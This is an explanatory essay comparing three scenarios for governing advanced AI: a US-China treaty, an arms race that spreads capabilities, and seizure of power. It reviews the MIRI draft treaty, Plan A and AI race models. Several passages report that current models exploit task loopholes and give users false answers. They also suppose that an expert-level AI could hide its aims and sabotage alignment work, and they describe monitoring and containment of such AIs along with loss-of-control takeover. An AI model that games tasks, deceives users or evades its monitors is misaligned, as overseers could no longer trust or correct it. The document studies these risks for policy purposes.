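# Three Scenarios for Governing Advanced AI: Treaty, Arms Race and Seizure of Power

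## The three scenarios and where they come from

Many people who study artificial intelligence expect it to become transformative, meaning it would affect the economy and power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of them also expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Views on what states would do about such a technology tend to fall into three groups. Either states bind themselves by a comprehensive treaty, or they race while the technology spreads to ever smaller groups, or one actor gets far enough ahead to take control quickly.

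Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would routinely walk through a data centre in Texas and compare the chips on the racks with a list, while American inspectors did the same outside Chongqing. They would start with the chips because the largest AI systems need enormous amounts of compute (the chips and computing work used to train and run AI), and buildings full of chips are hard to hide. Such checks, which each party uses to confirm that the others are keeping the agreement, are called verification. The danger is breakout, in which a party leaves the agreement, or secretly breaks it, and gets ahead before the others can respond.

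There are no inspectors in an arms race. One company could train a model that can help design a dangerous virus and keep it private. A competitor matches it some months later. Then somebody steals a copy, or another company publishes its own version as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can run and alter. This spread of a capability from the few who first have it to the many who get it later is usually called diffusion, and it can happen through release, theft, copying or falling cost. The capability may eventually reach non-state actors, which are any groups or people other than governments, including companies, militias, criminal gangs and individuals. How bad that would be depends on the offence-defence balance, or how much defenders must spend to cancel what attackers spend. If attack is cheap enough, states could lose their monopoly on force,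 which means being the only body in their territory that can use or license large-scale violence.

Seizure of power starts inside one laboratory or government programme. Its AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, and progress accelerates sharply in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Within months the leader has weapons and hacking tools that no rival can counter, and it orders every other government to close its AI programme. The leader now has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals even if they combine. If it uses that lead, the outcome is unipolarity, a world in which one state, coalition or system can impose its will on all others by military force.

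### The reasoning behind the division

All three scenarios come from asking whether anybody limits who may build the most powerful systems. A limit needs an authority that either has the major powers' consent, as in the treaty scenario, or can overrule them, as in the seizure of power. If nobody sets a limit, the arms race follows, in which competitors keep building, costs keep falling and the technology keeps spreading.

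A major power here is a state whose refusal would defeat a treaty, chiefly the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 blog essay, says that all the important AI chip designers and makers are in those two countries or what it calls their client states, and it doubts that any other country could do much with AI on its own. For some purposes, the other nuclear-armed states also count as major powers.

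The scheme seems complete because a limit either exists or does not, but the consequences people draw from each answer are less certain. Without limits, dangerous AI would not necessarily end up in the hands of small groups. The most advanced systems might stay so expensive that only a few states and companies can afford them, or rivals might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. AI may also turn out less powerful than its forecasters expect, in which case it would matter much less who controls it. And if people lose control of the systems they have built, the actor that takes control may not be human.

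The three scenarios are better understood as conditions the world can move between than as separate futures. Two frightened governments might sign a treaty in the middle of a race, or somebody might win the race before they do. A treaty may also break down and return its parties to where they began, but with more AI chips.

### Russell's forecast

People divided the future this way before they worried about AI. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell did it for nuclear weapons in an essay published as "The Future of Mankind" in 1950 and as "The Future of Man" in 1951. He predicted that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have happened: the end of human life, perhaps of all life on the planet; a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population; or a single world government "possessing a monopoly of all the major weapons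 of war".

Russell expected that, if matters drifted, Russia and the Western democracies would keep quarreling until Russia had a considerable store of atomic bombs, and that an atomic war would follow. He did not expect that war to kill everybody unless it came unexpectedly late. He saw a worse danger if the war settled nothing and the surviving states then rushed into technical development. He thought world government was the only alternative to these two disasters (The Japan Times, 2016). In present terms, both disasters are outcomes of the arms race. Russell did not distinguish between a world government that states join and one that a victor imposes.

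By the end of the century, none of Russell's three outcomes had happened. One explanation is that leaders changed their minds about nuclear war. Around 1950, politicians on both sides still spoke as if a country could win one, and Russell took them at their word, but most later accepted that both sides would lose. Another explanation is that neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, because bombs became about a thousand times more powerful and nobody built a reliable defence against long-range missiles. The 1972 treaty that capped missile defences helped preserve this situation. Russell's list didn't include a partial agreement of this kind between enemies.

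Luck is a less comfortable explanation. Perhaps there was about an even chance of nuclear war or something close to a world government, and by chance neither happened. A single outcome can't refute a forecast of even odds, but it does count against Russell's forecast, which made an exception only for the unforeseeable. In 2021, UnHerd suggested providence and the enduring power of conservatism as explanations, but neither helps much with making the next forecast.

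People who argue about AI draw opposite lessons from the episode. Sceptics of the three-way division conclude that such lists leave out the outcome in which several armed rivals neither fight to the finish nor merge. They suspect that unipolarity seems natural less because of evidence than because a single authority is easier to imagine than a balance among many. Others think Russell was right about the mechanism but wrong about the date. His argument relied on ever faster technical development. In their view, development slowed and deterrence had time to stabilise, but AI would now supply the acceleration he expected.

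The dates count against the claim that Russell was merely early. Economists usually place the start of the great slowdown in the 1970s, and by then deterrence had already survived two decades of very fast change, from the hydrogen bomb to the intercontinental missile. The sceptics have a stronger case, since the Cold War is a plain example of the outcome that Russell missed. Still, a half-century of nuclear deterrence is weak evidence about a technology that might let one side disarm the other. The world also did not stay evenly balanced. Around 2000 the United States had no serious economic or ideological rival, which some count as a partial success for Russell. But it never had the monopoly of weapons that Russell envisaged, because Russia and China kept their nuclear arsenals, and the American lead has shrunk since.

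### Bostrom's singleton

"Singleton", the most general term for a single authority in the AI debate, comes from Nick Bostrom's short philosophical note *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Bostrom, then at Oxford, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

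World government is only one kind of singleton. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nothing could thwart its plans. Even a moral code could be a singleton if it required people to favour those who follow it and enough people complied. A singleton could also contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does.

The note describes two ways a singleton might arise. An agency could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and then stop others from catching up. Or broad support could grow slowly as the harm from failing to coordinate became plain, perhaps after a catastrophic war, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the two world wars. These routes divide Russell's third outcome into two that correspond closely to the seizure of power and the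 comprehensive agreement, though Bostrom does not call them conquest and treaty.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that may defeat a world of many independent powers, such as arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war. He also warns that a bad singleton might last forever if its surveillance were good enough. When a single state goes bad, others can outcompete it, invade it, take in its emigrants or set an example for its reformers, but none of these remedies works under a bad singleton.

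Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. His main historical evidence is the long growth of political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. Germany and its neighbours fit this pattern well. About 300 sovereign states shared the Holy Roman Empire in 1648, and about seven share the same territory today. The pattern is less clear worldwide, and a trend towards larger units can stop well short of a singleton. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, and no European power absorbed the rest in the centuries after 1648.

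An AI treaty between states that keep their own armies and taxes would also stop short of a singleton. Even people who want such a treaty disagree about whether it could last without becoming a singleton. Some think an agreement lasts only if no signatory can fight off its enforcement, which would amount to unipolarity by consent. On that view, the treaty and the seizure of power lead to similar military arrangements but differ in who agreed to them and on what terms.

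### How recent schemes divide the same ground

Newer classifications differ mostly in what they sort, and a common one in AI governance sorts strategies. One strategy, cooperative development, relies on national and international regulation to give trustworthy developers the advantage and to get defensive uses of AI in place early. Another, strategic advantage, has the United States race to a dominant position, alone or with allies. The third, a global moratorium, slows or stops work on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

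The choice among these strategies depends largely on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. Long timelines favour cooperation, while short timelines and easy alignment favour the bid for advantage. If time is short and alignment is very hard, it no longer matters who builds transformative AI first, and only the moratorium is left. The scheme leaves out an unmanaged race because it includes only plans that somebody might recommend.

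*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, groups predictions about AI into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The extinction doctrine expects AI to develop about as fast and become about as powerful, but holds that humanity will lose control of it. The replacement doctrine is a looser family of less dramatic views, in which AI takes over much human work but the basic order of states and markets survives. The first two doctrines differ mainly over whether the builders of a superintelligence could keep it under control. No doctrine corresponds to a treaty, which is a policy rather than a belief about the technology, and none centres on the spread of advanced AI to small groups.

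*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes closest to the three-way division but adds a fourth scenario. In "Off Switch and Halt", states build the means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them. In the "US National Project", the US government races for unilateral control. In "Light-Touch", private development continues with little intervention, and in "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to interfere. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war and the lock-in of a bad political order. They rate the national project low on misuse and high on the other three dangers, and Light-Touch high on both misuse and loss of control. They rate the halt low on everything except lock-in, where it is medium. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,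 a non-profit that favours a halt.

The most recent scheme starts from a decision that an American president might face in 2028 or 2029. It belongs to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group published in July 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a call to slow things down until the world is ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained its five options in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

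- Plan S stands for "shut it all down".
- Plan A is the group's own proposal, a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence to about 2040.
- Plan B has the United States slow down a little for safety while it sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead.
- Plan C, "burn the lead", drops the sabotage and spends only the few months by which America is ahead.
- Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", is a race at full speed, with AI systems increasingly in charge of research and military work.

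In the group's short stories for Plans B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. These plan letters can be confused with those in the earlier *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which ranked plans by the political will behind them. In that ranking, Plan C depends on one leading company and its lead of two to nine months.

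| Scheme | Treaty | Race and diffusion | Seizure of power | Outside the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strategies | Global moratorium; part of cooperative development | None | Strategic advantage | Domestic side of cooperative development |
| Amadori and colleagues | None | None | Dominance doctrine | Extinction and replacement doctrines |
| Barnett and Scher | Off Switch and Halt | Light-Touch | US National Project | Threat of Sabotage |
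| AI Futures Project | Plans S and A | Plans B, C and D, as a race between states | A possible end of Plans B, C and D | None |

Every row of the table includes domination, but only Barnett and Scher make the spread of dangerous AI to malicious small groups central to a scenario. One reason is how these writers rank their concerns. Kokotajlo puts misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states last among his five main concerns because he expects better-funded defenders with better AI to win most contests, though he makes an exception for biological weapons. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, or who thinks attack takes far fewer resources than defence, would fill in more of the table's middle column.

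Other planners do not start from the question of who controls AI. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios ranging from a new AI winter (a long slump in progress) to an intelligence explosion. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from GO-Science, the British government's science office, combines six uncertainties into five narratives. Both sets are meant to test policies against contrasting futures, so they can include slow or disappointing progress, which the three-way division excludes from the start.

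### The position in late 2026

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail them by some months. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress and would slow if American progress did, so the gap is not a simple measure of what China could do alone. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research, which would set off an intelligence explosion, is the end of 2028.

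No binding agreement between the major powers limits frontier AI. Plan A is a private non-profit's proposal, and older arms control agreements offer little to build on. New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and, as Astral Codex Ten notes, expired in 2026.

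## The case for a comprehensive treaty

Advocates of a comprehensive treaty usually start by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere, because nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what its builders intend. If they are right, the country that builds it first is in as much danger as the countries that never tried, and a government can't protect its citizens just by staying out of the race.

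Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty based on this claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their evidence comes mostly from how developers build AI now. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or adjust the goals by hand. Current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and give users false answers, despite their developers' efforts to stop this. Scher and colleagues reason that developers who can't fix these easier problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones in time.

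That inference doesn't establish how large the risk is. To estimate it, they cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A survey of opinion is weak evidence about something that has never happened, but their argument doesn't need a precise figure. Governments already impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

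### Why partial membership would fail

Most arms control treaties do some good even when a few countries stay out. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 parties, and people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure would defeat the purpose of a treaty on superintelligence.

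Supporters of a treaty also expect someone less careful to overtake any state that stops alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Companies are in the same position. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him.

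The case for a treaty is strongest for people who think alignment is very hard. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, every government is better off when all of them stop, and the main task is to convince them of the danger. People who expect builders to keep control of their systems can also want a treaty, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might dominate everyone else. But in that case, a government that expects to win the race has a reason to refuse.

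### The MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, each party would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from building it. The draft's working definition of superintelligence is an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows how close developers can safely come to building one, so the parties would also ban work that brings developers materially closer. The aim is to stop development before AI systems can automate AI research.

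The core of the plan is a limit on training compute. Andrea Miotti had already proposed a treaty with a global compute cap in 2023. Scher and colleagues measure training compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and measure hardware against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
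| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years | 2 minutes to 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 2 years | More than 3 hours |

A stricter limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Before a run in the middle band, a developer would have to give inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the computing the run would need. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list.

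Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, had taken about 3×10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit. The treaty would let people keep using those models but ban training new ones of that size. The researchers would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited the amount of computing instead and left a safety margin. Because of that margin, the treaty would stop many models that are probably harmless, though its officials could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

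The table also shows why anyone could keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. That many chips would need two years to reach the banned level, and they cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals could afford. Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could still own their chips but might have to use them remotely. Chipmakers would send new chips only to monitored sites, and the parties could cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling for a breakout.

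Limits on hardware would soon stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

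For this reason the parties would also ban research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across many small sites, and better AI chips. Publishing, funding or teaching prohibited work would be illegal too, while research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, follow the careers of people who used to do restricted work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. During a halt lasting decades, governments would have to catch such groups too.

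The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that acts by consensus, so each would have a veto. They could admit other members later. A technical body under the council would set detailed rules, and in an emergency its director could immediately change the limits for 30 days.

Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member states. If any state appeared to be building superintelligence, whether or not it had signed, the parties could impose sanctions, then turn to hacking, seizing chips or military strikes on data centres. Force would be a last resort, the council would review each use of it, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues justify such force as self-defence. Enforcing the rules this way would also bind countries that never agreed to them,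 which comes close to unipolarity by consent, with two governments at the top.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version from May 2026, suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a popular movement could create it quickly. Until then, the two governments could take smaller steps. In one possible sequence, which the researchers do not specifically recommend, they would first promise jointly not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and later warn each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and try out inspections together before signing the full treaty.

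The treaty has no end date. World leaders might lift the halt once alignment researchers have had several years of success, experts agree that their methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to continue.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project also wants the United States and China to stop an uncontrolled race, but it designed Plan A to let AI keep improving. In the group's scenario, the deal delays superintelligence by about ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived.

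The scenario begins in the late 2020s, when a series of alarming advances convinces the American government that it can't control AI while it is racing. The president proposes a joint system of regulation, and China agrees. Because neither side trusts the other, the deal has to be safe for each of them even if the other cheats as hard as it can. In Astral Codex Ten's description, the two governments first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the factories. The governments then use sales records and other evidence to trace existing chips, although a small share would probably stay hidden. Finally, they move nearly all the chips into licensed data centres that both countries can audit.

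The monitoring equipment for these sites does not exist yet and might take a year or two to develop. It would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of the 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. While the system is being prepared, the two countries in the scenario stop all compute-heavy AI research for about six months in 2029.

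Plan A differs most visibly from the MIRI draft in how it treats research. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, including their algorithms and experiments. This would not cover customers' conversations, and the trained models would stay secure. Kokotajlo expects openness to help outsiders spot unsafe practices and see what values a company puts into its AI. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controlled the best systems. But a secret project could use the published methods too. Plan A's main protection against this is to slow the discovery of new algorithms, so that most progress comes from larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

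In the early 2030s, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek resume training better models. The models must stay below a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Each government regulates its own companies and checks what the others are doing, without a global regulator.

It is much less clear how the governments would agree on the ceiling. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that governments sign agreements precisely to get rules for settling such disputes. A Plan A co-author replied in the comments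 that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and considered even a loose arrangement a large improvement on the present. That is a fair reason to prefer Plan A to no deal, but it doesn't explain why the governments would make the careful decisions the scenario needs. The MIRI draft handles disagreement more simply, because either government can block a change and a deadlock leaves the halt in place.

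Around the mid-2030s, both countries pause AI development once systems roughly match the best human experts. They rely on what researchers call control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. The systems run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything the systems do and report anything suspicious to people. The pause comes before superintelligence because nobody involved thinks these measures would contain one.

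Meanwhile, huge numbers of these expert-level AIs work on alignment, and the pause can continue indefinitely if they do not solve it. If they succeed, governments hand some final powers to the AIs around 2040. Human leaders would still set policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch nuclear weapons during a coup. Readers who want a treaty mainly to keep people in charge may find this the hardest part to accept.

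Other countries join as observers with little real voting power and follow the rules in return for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. In the scenario, the economy grows so fast that the parties have to limit growth to one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizen's dividend" supports everyone else, starting at $25,000 per person in 2033. Astral Codex Ten calls this part of the plan a pleasant fantasy, but the basic deal on chips and inspections does not depend on it.

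### A long halt or controlled progress

The two camps are close in other respects. Kokotajlo commented on a draft of the MIRI treaty, and both plans begin with the same two countries and the same chips. The camps disagree about whether it is safer to halt AI progress for a long time or to let it continue slowly.

Astral Codex Ten argues that a halt of many decades would probably fail, partly because governments abandon agreements. New START is gone, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, inspectors will have little hope of finding everyone who might do it. Preventing such training forever could require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. A long delay would also leave people exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, including nuclear war and engineered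 pandemics.

A halt also lets a secret project narrow the gap with the open ones, because they have stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects continue and have far more chips, so a secret project should fall further behind.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might fail. They rely on the research ban to deal with improving technology, but Plan A considers such a ban too hard to sustain. The history of arms control gives mixed evidence on whether the treaty would last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, much longer than the examples Astral Codex Ten chose. But it let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while under an AI halt the leading powers would have to give up what they are competing for.

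The collapse of Plan A would pose its own danger, because the world would have kept adding chips while the deal was in force. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. If the deal broke down, an intelligence explosion could happen about ten times faster than it would have without the deal. Kokotajlo agrees that the parties might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. He proposes that they destroy the data centres built since the deal, but they would have to do so when they trusted each other least. A halt with a cap on chip production would leave less compute for a resumed race.

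The deepest disagreement is over whether to use powerful AI to make AI safe. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably not solve alignment even in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few. Scher and colleagues call relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble. Any AI capable enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous. It might also hide its aims and sabotage the work, and its supervisors would struggle to tell.

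Kokotajlo estimates that even if governments carried out Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%, which is above the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He still prefers Plan A because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Its risk should be compared with the risk under a long halt, including the risk that the halt collapses, but Scher and colleagues do not estimate that. The choice depends on whether one has more trust in governments to keep a halt treaty for decades or in guards and monitors to contain expert-level AI under Plan A, and there is little track record for either.

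### Objections to the goal

Some critics object mainly to the surveillance these treaties would make possible. If businesses, political campaigns and private people all come to depend on AI, anyone who can monitor its use can monitor nearly everything. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A would give governments physical access to the data going in and out of most AI systems. Companies could run some consumer AI without storing conversations, but full privacy would be limited to less capable models running on at most 100,000 H100s' worth of chips worldwide. The plan allows a million times as much computing without such privacy. The critic also sees nothing to stop a government from later dropping the privacy rules and keeping the monitoring equipment.

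Replying for the AI Futures Project, one author argued that surveillance would be worse in a race, when fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He added that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use. Another commenter correctly noted that the American government can already obtain conversations from AI companies, but it usually has to give a reason, and the company can object. Direct access to the hardware would remove that check. The group's best point is that competition among many countries would give users alternatives. Even so, if the plan would work with much more private use, the published version seems to have more monitoring than it needs.

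Scher and colleagues face a similar charge and acknowledge that a government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. Their inspectors would mainly need to know whether chips are training new models or running old ones, which should reveal less about individual users than Plan A's monitoring. But their treaty would police scientific research much more heavily.

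People can escape surveillance by running open-weight models on their own machines or through a small company they trust. Plan A would ban new advanced models of this kind. The critic compares them to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it, because they can switch to it when they need to and because regular users do not stand out. Plan A's defenders answer that terrorists could use an advanced open model to engineer a pandemic. But one of its authors also said that the plan would work without the ban, and that better defences against disease might prevent the worst outcomes. The MIRI draft would leave existing open models in use, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, but it would restrict how much anyone can retrain them. It would allow new open models only below the training ceiling.

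Both treaties would also delay benefits such as new medicines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and would reduce it by keeping current AI services and specialised research. Plan A's supporters say it would hardly feel like a delay, with cures for cancer by 2035 and an economy growing faster than most AI enthusiasts expect. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would change society over the next twenty years as much as the internet did. If he is right, a halt would do less harm than it might seem, though it would still hurt patients who needed a treatment that only better AI could find.

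A related complaint, from the AI policy writer Séb Krier, is that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves little room for the uncomfortable trial and error of real life. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) says the exact opposite is true. That is a reasonable reply about the ceiling, since governments could raise it in steps and stop when something went wrong. It is weaker for publication, because nobody can take back an algorithm once everyone has it.

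The most common objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no need for protection against it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), calls this the strongest and loudest objection and in some ways the best. Astral Codex Ten accepts that if AI brings only a few clever products in the 2040s, the whole argument for Plan A fails. In that case, the MIRI treaty would be a worse mistake than Plan A, because it would have stopped the training of large new models from its first day. Under Plan A, companies could keep improving their models and might never reach the mid-2030s pause, so the main losses would be the money spent on inspections and some privacy.

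## The case that an arms race will spread the technology to small groups

People who fear an AI arms race think competition pushes everyone to move faster and take more risks than they would like. They also think nobody can keep the resulting capabilities in a few hands, so dangerous ones will eventually reach groups that governments can neither deter nor find in time. Game theorists have examined the claim about competition closely, but the claim about spread has much less theory behind it, even though the forecast of failing states depends on it.

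### Why states and companies race

Political scientists explain many arms races with the security dilemma. A state that arms to protect itself can't prove that it has no other purpose, so its rivals arm too, and all end up less safe. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that warnings about the technology go largely unheeded because an American slowdown could soon let China pull ahead. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, although both would be safer if both held back.

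Companies are under similar pressure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the more firms there are, the larger the share each devotes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI would, on average, do more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. That would help explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it.

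### One race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

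Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and winning is worth s more to it than losing. The cut also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by half a point. Each team therefore gains by cutting safety as long as s is above one half. Both teams stop at one half, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

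With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so the extra danger costs it only a fifth of a point. Safety falls to 20% and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. For n teams, the general formula is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Keeping µ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
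|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the teams safer in every row. Surprisingly, they are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. When every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. These percentages only illustrate how the model works, since nobody has measured enmity between AI companies or how much speed they gain by cutting safety.

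In this model, a state with even the smallest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so that a state slightly behind can still win. The more a small lead matters, the more dangerous the race usually becomes. Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. Unless small leads are very decisive, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy.

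Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But when the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans learned that they had a close rival in space and sped up. A few cases chosen to fit a model can't confirm it, but they show that both reactions happen.

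### When racers might stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models a race between two firms. If the danger is small compared with the profit from better technology, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. If the danger is large, each would rather stop if the other stops too. In that case, if each can see when the other stops, both will stop before the danger gets too high. But if news of a stop travels slowly, or each suspects that the other will never stop, they may race until disaster.

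*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again. It finds that restraint is harder to keep up when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This differs from the 2013 model's finding that ignorance is safest because the teams in that model choose their safety level once, while these firms can watch each other and answer restraint with restraint. Real companies also adjust as they go, so the newer models are probably the better guide, but they keep much of what they build private for a time.

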